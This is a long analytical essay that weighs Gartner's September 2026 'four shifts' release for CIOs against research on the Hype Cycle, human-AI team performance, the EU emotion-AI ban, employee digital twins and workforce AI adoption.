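# Gartner's four shifts shaping the future of work for CIOs, September 2026

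## What Gartner announced and how to read it

On 9 September 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner issued a press release about how people will work with artificial intelligence (AI). Gartner addressed it to chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who are responsible for an organisation's technology and usually have a large say in where it uses AI. Gartner (2026) told CIOs to prepare for four "shifts" in the way people work, and warned against using AI mainly to cut staff. Alongside the warning, it forecast that by 2029, 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them will "need to be rehired". Many newspapers and trade sites reported the forecast the next day.

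### Gartner and its clients

Gartner sells advice, mostly by subscription. Clients pay for access to written research and to the analysts who produce it. The company, based in Stamford, Connecticut, took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to Daily Research News' *Gartner Momentum Slows* (2026). In the last three months of that year, the subscription business, which Gartner calls Insights, brought in $1,283 million out of about $1,753 million, or nearly three quarters, according to quarterly results carried by 01net. Most of the rest comes from conferences and consulting, for which Gartner reported full-year revenue of $645 million and $552 million respectively.

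Gartner prefers to measure its size by contract value, roughly the annual value of its active subscriptions. *Gartner (NYSE: IT) raises its full-year outlook* (Griffin, 2026) put this at $5.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 2.5% from a year earlier. Two groups of clients matter for reading the September release. Gartner told its shareholders that technology vendors, the companies that make and sell the products it writes about, accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value in 2024. Departments outside IT, such as human resources and finance, account for almost another quarter. That leaves about half for CIOs and other technology executives.

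Gartner states that no third party influences its research, and vendors are a minority of its clients, but its own commercial interest is perhaps more relevant. It recommends that CIOs redesign jobs and retrain people rather than use AI only to reduce headcount. Redesign and retraining involve years of decisions, which give a CIO more reason to pay for advice than a headcount cut with a simple target and an end date. The release ends with notices for Gartner's CIO conference and its AI advice tool. The recommendation may still be right, but it is worth checking against evidence from people who do not sell advice.

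### The release of 9 September 2026

Gartner's spokesperson in the release is Tori Paulman, who holds the title of VP Analyst. Gartner's profile *Tori Paulman* credits them with launching the company's first Hype Cycle for the Future of Work in 2023, and with leading its Digital Worker Survey, a regular study of how employees use workplace technology, since 2022. Paulman argues that executives will look back on the early years of AI and see that they made a mistake in thinking that "work automation was the point, when workforce amplification was the opportunity". The four shifts spell out what Gartner wants organisations to do instead:

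1. Expand human capability, by treating AI as a "toolmate", a tool with an identity that takes part in work somewhat as a colleague does.
2. Build a workforce that adapts to AI as skills and roles change, and does more than adopt new software.
3. Deepen context, judgment and meaning, so that workers still know why a process runs as it does once AI is part of it.
4. Lay a foundation for "compound value", meaning that each new use of AI is faster, cheaper and safer to build than the one before.

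Gartner makes two numbered predictions alongside the shifts. One is the rehiring prediction, and Gartner adds that rehiring will often come "at a significantly higher cost". The other, under the fourth shift, is that by 2027 competitors that reinvest their AI gains will have "eclipsed" 75% of the organisations that prioritise taking those gains as cost savings.

Gartner gives no method for either prediction in the release. It cites no survey, layoff count or model, and gives no range or confidence level for the figures. For more detail, it refers readers to *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work, 2026*, a report for paying clients. Gartner has long offered free summaries and charged for the full analysis. *Believe the hype*, an old, undated WHYY item, reported that a full Hype Cycle report cost $7,500 while a one-page synopsis was free online.

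Other editions give some idea of what clients receive. Each entry in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) has a definition, an explanation of its importance and business impact, lists of drivers and obstacles, and recommendations for users. Crable (2025), in *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Future of Work 2025*, summarised last year's edition of the report behind the September release. It combined survey results with estimates of how long each technology would take to mature. For instance, "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software and ignore the code itself, was estimated to be less than two years from maturity. The client report may well contain reasoning for the two predictions, but only Gartner's clients can examine it.

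A notice on the page for the 2024 report describes Gartner's publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". It is sensible to read both numbers that way, because they are the judgement of analysts who talk to many companies but don't show how they reached them.

Press coverage added no evidence for the forecast. *A third of employees laid off due to AI will need to be rehired* (Gibson, 2026) reproduced the release almost word for word, with no outside comment, and its headline rounded 30% up to a third.

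### The Hype Cycle and the Trough of Disillusionment

The Hype Cycle is a chart that Gartner first published in 1995 and now issues in more than 150 versions covering different fields. Each version places technologies as points along a single curve. The vertical axis stands for expectations, and the horizontal axis for time and the proven value of the technology. The curve climbs steeply, falls, and then rises again more gently to a level stretch. Gartner divides it into five stages:

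1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: use increases and success stories circulate, but there is more hype than proof.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off as early adopters report performance problems and low returns on their investment.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters begin to see benefits, and others work out how to adapt the technology to their own organisations.
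5. Plateau of Productivity: more users see practical benefits and the technology becomes mainstream.

Gartner puts the usual journey at three to five years and adds that some innovations "fall off along the way".

Paulman says in the release that "early AI investments" are now hitting the Trough. In Gartner's vocabulary, this means that companies that spent money on AI early have got less than they expected so far and become less enthusiastic. AI itself can still be improving while they wait for a return. The phrase is less precise than Gartner's chart, which plots individual technologies, because "early AI investments" could cover dozens of them at different stages.

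Paulman also concludes that the challenge for executives "is no longer technological" and lies in using AI to amplify people. The chart alone cannot support this. By Gartner's definition, performance problems are one of the two complaints that put a technology in the Trough, and those problems are often technological, as when a company's AI tool gives customers wrong answers. Gartner would need evidence about why particular AI projects disappointed to show that management is now the main obstacle.

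### How well the Hype Cycle has held up

Researchers have tested the chart itself, with poor results. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) begin with the theory. They point out that the curve combines a wave of expectations that rises and collapses with the S-curve of technical progress, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. This is awkward because the chart plots both on one vertical axis, although what people hope for and what a machine can do are different quantities.

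The two researchers then followed 46 technologies through Gartner's Hype Cycles for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. They compared Gartner's results for three of them with two outside measures, the numbers of news articles and search requests. The three were tidal power, photovoltaic generation and integrated gasification combined cycle, a type of power station that turns a fuel such as coal into gas before burning it. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model to quantify its analyses.

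The test is small, covering only three technologies in one industry. But its use of news counts fits the chart. In a guide published during the years in question, Gartner (2003) labelled the vertical axis "Visibility", which news articles measure rather well. This weakens an objection that a defender of the chart could raise, that news counts measure attention, which is not quite the same as expectations.

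Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, avoided the problem of outside measures by looking for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. They found "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They suggested that future work keep the underlying observation, that expectations often peak, give way to disappointment and then recover, and build it into existing models of how technologies develop, though not necessarily through the Hype Cycle. Martin Steinert worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

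The third review is by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, who wrote a retrospective of the charts after finding no useful one, as he recounts in Machine Learning Times' reprint of *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The 1995 chart already had a mixed record. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that nobody remarks on it. Emergent computing vanished from public view, and speech recognition, which had seemed nearly ready, took decades longer to mature. Icon Ventures said the predictions of 20 years had held up "Not that well." Mullany also concluded that observers missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream, and that many technologies simply die, according to a list of his lessons in *Worth Reading* (2020) on the networking blog ipSpace.net. His review is one practitioner's reading in hindsight, without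 the controls of an academic study, but it covers far more years than the other two and reaches a similar conclusion.

The technologies that died out matter most for the claim about AI. The 2003 guide said that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through the pattern. If many never reach the later stages, a technology in the Trough may not recover, though being there isn't a sign of failure either.

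The chart can still be useful because it gives buyers of new technology a common language for discussing the risks of moving too early, moving too late or giving up too soon. Gartner suggests that clients match their timing to their appetite for risk. A company willing to lose money on some bets may move early, while a more moderate one will want a sound comparison of costs and benefits first. The 2003 guide warned against adopting a technology because it is fashionable or missing out on one because it is not. This advice is useful to an executive under pressure from a board or a salesperson, even if some technologies don't follow the curve.

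The chart also affects the market it describes. Crable, who writes for a consultancy that helps vendors deal with analysts, recommends that vendors align their products and messaging with the chart. When they do, a technology's position on the curve helps shape expectations about it.

The studies undermine the Hype Cycle as a forecasting tool. None of them examined the future-of-work version or tested a numerical prediction such as the 30% figure, which has to be judged on other evidence. The Trough in the September release seems best read modestly, as a judgment by Gartner's analysts that many early buyers of AI are disappointed. Surveys of those buyers can confirm or contradict that judgment, but the curve cannot be used to predict what will happen to them next.

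### Automation and amplification

The release centres on the contrast between automation, which means using AI to do a task in place of a person, and amplification, Gartner's word for using AI to increase what a person can do. A simple example suggests that these are mostly different decisions about how to use the same technology.

Suppose a company employs 100 customer-support agents and gives them an AI tool that drafts replies. Each agent becomes 15% more productive, handling 115 enquiries in the time 100 used to take. The old workload now needs 100 ÷ 1.15 agents, or about 87. The 15% gain frees 13 posts rather than 15 because the smaller team has to cover all the original work. Management can do at least three things with the freed capacity.

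| Decision | Agents in support | Enquiries handled, where 100 is the old volume | The other 13 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut posts | 87 | 100 | Lose their jobs |
| Serve more customers | 100 | 115 | Stay in support |
| Move people | 87 | 100 | Take up new work in the company |

The AI tool drafts the same replies and saves the same amount of time in every row, so the task is automated in all three. The company reduces its number of employees only in the first row. Gartner's advice in effect favors the other two, and the last is close to what it calls a "talent remix", in which a company reshapes roles and moves workers from less productive work to new opportunities. The rehiring prediction applies only to the first row. If it held for this company in the simplest way, about four of the 13 would be back on a payroll by 2029.

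Management's options are limited, however. Serving more customers is only worthwhile if there are more to serve, or if existing ones have been waiting too long for an answer. Moving 13 people requires useful work elsewhere that they have some chance of learning. Cutting posts doesn't depend on any of these conditions, which may be why it tempts companies that are short of money or not growing.

The technology also has some influence. With a tool that drafts replies, an agent still has to check and send each one. A system that resolved most enquiries from start to finish might free 60 agents instead of 13. A company that could easily find other work for 13 people might have none for 60.

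## Shift 1: working with AI as a toolmate

Gartner's first shift concerns how employees work with AI day to day. Gartner claims that the most successful companies will use AI to strengthen their employees' judgment, creativity, leadership and decision making "rather than replace them". It also says companies should keep a person accountable for the work. This forecast about companies assumes that, on individual tasks, a person working with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. If AI alone does better, an employer needs a different reason to keep the person on the task. Hundreds of experiments bear on this assumption, and on average it does not hold.

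### What a toolmate is

Gartner's *Forget About AI Colleagues. Meet the AI Toolmates*, an undated article for technology leaders, defines a toolmate as AI that has a distinct identity, communicates in both directions, and works visibly within a workflow. The reply-drafting tool in the customer-support example could qualify if it appeared in each enquiry under a name such as "reply assistant", asked the support agent for a missing order number, and left its drafts where other staff could see them.

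A toolmate falls somewhere between ordinary software and a colleague:

| | Who starts the work | What it may do unprompted | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool, such as a spell-checker | The user | Very little | Software |
| Toolmate | The user or the toolmate | Suggest, draft, ask questions | Software with a name and an access record, outside headcount |
| Autonomous agent | The agent, once someone has set a goal | Act within limits set by the company | Software with delegated authority |
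| Human teammate | Anyone on the team | Whatever the job allows | Employee with pay, rights and duties |

Gartner's article sets no firm limit on what a toolmate may do, so the line between toolmate and agent is partly an interpretation. In an April release about workflow software, Gartner (2026) distinguished assistive AI from agents by whether the system has delegated authority. By that test, a toolmate that drafts a refund is assistive, but it becomes an agent if it pays the refund without asking for approval.

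Gartner also wants companies to distinguish clearly between toolmates and people. It recommends task-based names ("workflow assistant" rather than "digital colleague") and advises against counting toolmates in labor budgets or workforce figures, since calling AI "digital labor" can frighten staff. Yet the same article tells leaders to treat choosing a toolmate as a hiring decision, and offers personas such as the Bureaucrat for compliance work and the Maverick for fast results. Gartner's *The New Rules of Human-AI Collaboration and Teamwork*, written for HR leaders, calls AI a "teammate". In a 2024 Gartner survey, 71% of workers said they saw interactive AI that way.

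### The other four technologies

Gartner lists four more technologies that can support the shift:

- Digital coaching applications. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Coaching Applications Reviews and Ratings*, a page on Gartner's software-review site, describes products that use open-ended questions to make employees reflect on their actions and decisions. They should remember earlier sessions and keep transcripts away from system administrators.
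- Emotion AI. This assesses people's emotional states from video, voice, sensors and software, according to Gartner (2025) in a release about sales technology.
- Employee digital twin. In a talk titled Gartner's *Will You Have a Digital Twin of the Employee?* (2024), the analyst Helen Poitevin discussed a virtual representation of a person that learns to anticipate and emulate how they behave.
- AI avatar of the employee. An avatar is the face, voice or chat window that appears in an employee's place. A twin may operate behind it, and Gartner often mentions the two together.

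Coaching perhaps fits the stated aim best, since a good coach leaves the decision with the employee. Twins and avatars are harder to classify because they can save an expert from answering the same question 50 times, but they can also do the expert's work when the expert is gone.

### Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

Gartner's premise requires synergy, which means that a person and AI working together outperform whichever of the two does better alone. Synergy is easy to confuse with augmentation, a less strict measure used when a study compares a person using AI with a person working without it.

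*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems could be combined. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

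Most of that research predates the general use of generative AI, so its average may be out of date. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis using only experiments on generative AI. They covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but the pair fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. That loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out experiments with unusual results.

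The second figure is less reliable than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, under 9%, came from experiments that also measured AI working alone. Results vary widely between experiments, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably reflects older models more than those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may help their users more, but it is also harder for a person working with a newer model to outperform that model working alone.

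An experiment described in the 2024 review suggests why the pair so often loses. Participants did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments in that review, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are poor at it overrule the AI at the wrong times and lower its accuracy. Across the 2024 data, the pair did 0.46 better than the better partner alone when people were stronger, and 0.54 worse when AI was stronger.

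Even skilled people add little if they make the same mistakes as the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out mathematically when this happens. Suppose, for example, that an AI's forecasts have a typical error of 1 and a person's have a typical error of 1.5, neither is consistently too high or too low, and the team submits the average of the two. The expected squared error of that average is (1² + 1.5² + 2 × r × 1 × 1.5) ÷ 4, where r is the correlation between the two sets of errors. The AI's own expected squared error is 1, so the average is better only if r is below 0.25. Giving the AI's forecast more weight could raise that limit to about 0.67, but the team would need to know beforehand which forecaster was more accurate. The paper tested current models on real forecasting questions and found that their errors generally overlap too much with people's. Prompts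 designed to make the models err differently had limited success.

### Professional decisions

Some of the most direct tests of working with AI come from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In another, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, tested AI as either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

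A modest sample can miss a small benefit, so a trial that finds no clear advantage doesn't prove that the doctor adds nothing. Still, the results cast some doubt on Gartner's premise, and the AI in such comparisons is improving. In April, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported on research in *Science* in which an AI model outperformed physicians at diagnosing patients.

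In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists' average accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about 5% fewer errors. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the more accurate ones gained less from AI.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking default judgments, which courts grant when one side fails to respond. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, and spent 24% to 34% less time on each requirement they checked. This is good evidence of augmentation on a decision task, but it doesn't establish synergy, which would also require the pair to be more accurate than the assistant alone.

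Professionals can also do worse with bad AI advice than with none. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Creative work at Procter & Gamble

The evidence is more favorable to Gartner when people have to produce something new. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The published version covers 791 professionals who spent a day in mid-2024 working on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert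 judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

Compared with individuals working without AI, the gains in quality were:

- 0.24 standard deviations for pairs without AI
- 0.37 for individuals with AI
- 0.39 for pairs with AI

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped people work outside their specialism. Technical staff without AI mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Participants with AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, though only over a single day.

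The experiment supports Gartner on creativity, but less so on judgment. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users still finished ahead because their ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that AI tends to agree with its users, and that people may absorb an idea less deeply when AI helped write it.

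The experiment had no AI-only condition, so it measures augmentation and cannot test synergy. This matters because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text in their final proposals. GPT-4 alone might have scored nearly as well, or the participants' prompts and checking might have made the difference. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the researchers had previously been a paid consultant for the company.

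### Where the premise fails

The premise fails most clearly when the task is choosing among set answers and AI is already better at this than the people involved. Some kinds of diagnosis and fraud detection are probably examples. The premise holds up better where people are stronger than the AI, and where they create something open-ended. In the 2024 review, creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19 over the better partner alone, but this came from only 34 results, too few to rule out chance.

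How a company divides work between people and AI also seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole of it. They warn that this is a correlation, which other features of the experiments might explain. But it suggests a version of Shift 1 that fits the evidence better, in which a company could let AI make the routine decisions at which it excels and give people the cases where they have information it lacks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for moving people toward specifying, verifying and overseeing work, and adds that this change has so far barely appeared in labor-market data.

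Gartner's forecast is about whether companies prosper, which none of these experiments measured. Most jobs involve many tasks, and an AI that outperforms people at one cannot necessarily do the rest. A company may also need a person involved for legal or ethical reasons, and then the right test is augmentation, which AI passes comfortably. These are sound reasons to keep people, but they don't show that a person and an AI together perform best.

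Gartner is less firm elsewhere. In an April release, it predicted that by 2028 over half of enterprises will stop paying for assistive AI such as copilots and will prefer systems that commit to results. A toolmate is close to the products those companies would drop. Gartner (2025) also set out four scenarios for people and AI at work, two of which involve fewer workers, and told leaders to be ready to support all four. The advice to strengthen employees "rather than replace them" applies only to the other two.

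### Emotion AI and the European ban

One of the five technologies is AI that infers people's emotions, which the EU's AI Act has banned in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if an employee consents. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that rely on biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, but not software that only analyses the wording of a message. A system that warns a drowsy driver is not inferring an emotion, because tiredness counts as a physical state.

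The ban leaves little room for software that detects emotion in calls to a customer-support centre. Companies cannot use software that scores agents' stress or enthusiasm from their voices. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that detects anger in a customer's voice, though other rules on AI and privacy still apply. Both voices are on the same call, so the company would have to make sure that the system analyses only the customer's. The ban would probably also cover a digital coach that judged an employee's mood from their voice.

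In its October 2025 release on sales, Gartner placed emotion AI in the Trough of Disillusionment and called privacy and government rules a major barrier, citing the AI Act's ban in education. The September 2026 release recommends emotion AI for the workforce without mentioning the law. A CIO with staff in Europe would be wise to avoid the technology, except for safety uses that a lawyer has approved.

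### Who owns the copy of an employee

Employee twins are already in use. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* describes how Bloor Research built a text-based twin, Digital Richard, to answer questions on behalf of an employee named Skellett. The company now offers a twin to every new employee. One analyst used theirs to manage a phased retirement, and another's twin covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire. Other uses include training new staff and dangerous work (IT Brew, 2025).

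In the maternity cover case, the twin may well have extended what the analyst could do, but it also took the place of a temporary worker. If that worker would have cost $30,000, the employer saved $30,000 less the cost of running the twin. An ordinary salary gives the analyst no share of that saving, even though the twin's value comes from the analyst's knowledge.

In a January list of trends for chief human resources officers, Gartner (2026) predicted that employees will demand payment for training their digital copies and for the use of those copies long after they leave. It advised companies to update their AI rules to "protect and reward employees' likeness". The September release lists twins and avatars without this advice, so a CIO who reads only that release could miss it.

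Ownership of a twin is complicated because different rules cover different parts of it. In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns the copyright in documents that employees write as part of their jobs, and those documents may supply much of the training material. Separate laws, which vary by country, protect the employee's face, voice and personal data. The habits of judgment that Gartner says make a good employee worth copying don't fit well into either category.

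A contract can settle much of this in advance. In Fierce Network's *The undead workforce*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer draws a comparison with professional sports, where teams routinely pay players for the use of their image. The comparison is helpful, but most workers have less bargaining power than a star player, and a new recruit at a large company usually can't negotiate. A fair agreement would at least state what the company may copy, whether the employee gets a fee for continued use, and when the company must switch the twin off. An end date protects the employer too, because a twin of someone who left three years ago may give confident answers about a process that has since changed.

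### Who answers for a toolmate's mistake

Gartner wants to preserve accountability, and its toolmate article recommends training staff, carrying out audits, and tracking each toolmate's identity, access and performance. These measures help a company find out what went wrong, but they don't settle who is responsible. Software can't be responsible, because it can't pay damages or lose a job.

The company is most likely to be responsible to customers for its AI toolmate's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but a company should not expect to avoid liability by giving its toolmate a name and a personality.

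Responsibility inside the company is harder to assign. Suppose a toolmate drafts a reply that promises a refund the customer isn't entitled to, and a support agent sends it. The agent approved the reply, but if management expects 70 replies in a seven-hour day, the agent has six minutes to read each enquiry, check the draft against company policy and send it. A deeper problem is that the person approving the work may be worse at the task than the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were right 55% of the time had the final say over an AI that was right 73% of the time, and their approval was a poor safeguard against its errors.

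It seems fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the mistake. The agent would answer for errors that a competent person could spot in the time available, and the manager who chose the toolmate and set the targets would answer for the rest. To do this, the company would need a record of what the toolmate drafted, what the agent changed and how long the agent had. The record would also show how fast and how carefully each agent works, so the company would have to decide before the first dispute who may read it.

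## Shift 2: a workforce that adapts to AI

Gartner's second shift concerns how a company organises all of its staff, while the first concerns how one employee works with AI. The heading in the release calls for a workforce that "Adapts (Not Just Adopts)". A company adopts AI when its employees have the tools and use them, and adapts when it also changes skills, roles and workflows (the steps by which work passes from one person or system to the next). Gartner says this takes employees who keep learning, work across disciplines and cope well with changing roles.

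The customer-support company with 100 agents has adopted its drafting tool once most replies start from an AI draft. To adapt, it might let agents approve refunds that used to need a supervisor, train some of them to diagnose product faults, and find new work for the 13 people the tool has freed. Log-in counts would measure adoption but none of these changes.

In October 2025, Gartner (2025) similarly distinguished "AI readiness" from "human readiness". The more than 700 CIOs it had surveyed that July expected that by 2030, people using AI would do 75% of IT work, AI alone would do 25%, and people without AI would do none. If they are even roughly right, every company's IT department will be using AI by then, so adopting it will no longer distinguish one company from another.

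### What Gartner tells companies to build

The release lists five things to invest in and defines none of them. Older Gartner material fills most of the gaps.

AI literacy is the vaguest. In February, Gartner (2026) described an "AI literacy gap" among marketing chiefs, based on a survey of 402 senior marketing leaders from August to October 2025. While 65% expected AI to change their role dramatically within two years, only 32% thought the role needed significantly different skills. This suggests complacency, but it doesn't show what an AI-literate person knows. The EU's AI Act defines AI literacy more helpfully, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

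AI-enabled skills management software identifies what employees can do and matches them to jobs, projects or training. Gartner (2024) includes internal talent marketplaces, where staff find openings inside their own company, in this category. Eightfold, which sells this kind of software, says in *2023 Gartner® innovation insight for AI-enabled skills management* that older systems depend on a fixed list of skills that soon goes out of date.

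Digital dexterity is a Gartner term for "the ability and ambition to use technology for better business outcomes", in the words of a Gartner analyst quoted in TechRepublic's *Digital dexterity* (2021). Gartner (2019) described it as a set of mindsets, beliefs and behaviors that help people "launch, finish and capitalize on digital initiatives". In the same release, Gartner reported that highly dexterous employees were over three times more likely than moderately dexterous ones to gain value from such initiatives. That finding is partly circular, because the definition already includes capitalizing on them.

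Gartner's best-known figure on whether executives are "AI-savvy" is based on their bosses' opinions. In a survey of 456 CEOs and other senior executives from June to November 2024, CEOs considered only 44% of their CIOs AI-savvy (Gartner, 2025). A CEO who knows little about AI may not be a good judge.

The last item, workstyle analytics, is software that studies employees' digital activity to find out how work gets done.

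A company could measure each of the five cheaply or usefully. The measures below are suggestions and don't come from Gartner.

| | Cheap measure | More useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Courses completed | Share of planted errors that staff catch in AI drafts |
| AI-enabled skills management | Employee profiles in the system | Share of vacancies filled from inside, and how those people do a year later |
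| Digital dexterity | Score on an attitude survey | Weeks a team needs to regain its old speed after a change of software |
| Workstyle analytics | Activity recorded | Workflow problems that the data helped to fix |
| AI-savvy executives | The CEO's opinion | How closely AI projects match what the executive forecast |

Attitude surveys can also reflect differences that have little to do with skill. Gartner (2018) ranked workers in the United States, Germany and Britain above those in France, Singapore and Japan for digital dexterity. Part of the difference was openness to working away from an office, which Gartner said depends on things like population density. A worker in a small flat in Singapore may prefer the office for reasons unrelated to their skill with software.

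### How ready companies say they are

In a December 2025 poll of 197 senior executives and business leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 27% had a comprehensive AI strategy and 20% believed their workforce was truly ready for AI. The 20% figure reflects respondents' opinions rather than a test of workers' skills, and it would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sample were random.

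HR leaders seem to have even less confidence in managers. Only 8% believed their managers had the skills to use AI effectively, according to an October release by Gartner (2025). Yet one in three of the 114 HR leaders Gartner surveyed that July said their organisation expected employees to perform better when they used AI.

Gibson (2026), in *CIOs and CHROs are worlds apart in understanding AI impacts*, reported in October that just 38% of chief human resources officers (CHROs) and CIOs, the two executives who would have to lead the change, share an understanding of how AI affects the future of work. Her article gives no sample size or survey date. It's also unclear whether 38% of pairs at the same company agreed with each other, or 38% of executives believed they agreed with their counterpart. Alongside this finding, Gartner recommends that HR staff temporarily join AI project teams, so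 that someone deals with the effect on jobs while the team is still designing the system.

Gartner surveyed 2,002 CIOs and technology executives from May to July 2026. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% had explicit plans to redesign roles for a workforce of people and AI agents. Those with plans were 2.4 times more likely to be "vanguards", Gartner's name for CIOs who deliver better business results and say their CEO sees high value in AI. Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery concluded that "the true vanguard differentiator lies in workforce redesign".

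The figures don't support such a strong claim. Suppose that a share p of CIOs without plans to redesign roles are vanguards, so that 2.4p of those with plans are. Since 4% of CIOs have plans, vanguards with plans make up 0.04 × 2.4p = 0.096p of the whole sample, and vanguards without plans make up 0.96p. Whatever p is, about 9% of vanguards have plans (0.096 / 1.056). The plans may still help, but roughly nine in ten vanguards reached that status without one.

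Work may be changing even where there is no plan. In Mullery's example, designers start to do testing and testers take part in design, which can happen without a formal program. Employees also adapt on their own. According to an October 2025 Gartner release reposted by Global CIO Forum, 38% of employees said technology had forced them to create new processes, and 41% said they had to work around formal ones. Some of these changes will be useful inventions, while others will just be ways of coping with bad software.

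### Why broad AI use and productivity go together

Gartner's largest source on the shift is its Global Labor Market Survey, which covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Gartner reported in May that employees who were proficient with AI across several uses were twice as likely as others to be highly productive. They were also more likely to produce work of high quality, by a factor of 2.3, and to improve how their organisation's processes run, by a factor of 3.2. However, 19% of employees said AI saved them no time at all. Gartner advises leaders to stop counting hours saved and instead track how deeply people use AI and how varied their uses are.

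This advice assumes that broad use makes people productive. But people who are already good at their jobs may use AI more broadly because they have more time to experiment and learn new tools faster. Another factor, such as seniority, could also cause both, since 73% of the highly productive users in the survey were managers or executives. A manager's week might include budgets, reports, hiring and email, which offer more uses for AI than a job with one main task.

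An invented company of 10,000 people shows how strongly seniority alone could link broad AI use to high productivity. AI has no effect on productivity at this company, and 38% of its 3,000 managers and 6% of its 7,000 other staff are highly productive whether or not they use AI broadly. The only other difference between the groups is that 60% of managers use AI broadly, against 20% of other staff.

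| | Broad AI users | Of whom highly productive | Everyone else | Of whom highly productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1,800 | 684 | 1,200 | 456 |
| Other staff | 1,400 | 84 | 5,600 | 336 |
| Total | 3,200 | 768 (24%) | 6,800 | 792 (12%) |

Broad users are twice as likely to be highly productive, and managers make up 73% of the highly productive group. Both results match Gartner's, yet this company would gain nothing by teaching more people to use AI broadly. Gartner could test the explanation by comparing people at the same job level, but its release doesn't include such a comparison.

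The same doubt applies to Gartner's finding that employees with a positive outlook on AI are 3.4 times more likely to be highly productive. They may feel positive about AI because it has already helped them.

### The trial at 66 firms

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the tool, so managers and enthusiasts end up in both groups in similar proportions. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. The researchers used the software's activity records to follow them for six months.

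Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. Access turned roughly 36% of workers into regular users, and the larger estimate is based on the assumption that they account for the whole saving (1.3 ÷ 0.36 is about 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, that estimate is too high. The November 2025 version of the paper gives a saving of two hours a week.

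Little else changed. Workers used Copilot most often in meetings, but spent as much time in them as before. They also did not become the main editor of more documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed only what they could change without their colleagues' agreement, such as how they handled their inboxes.

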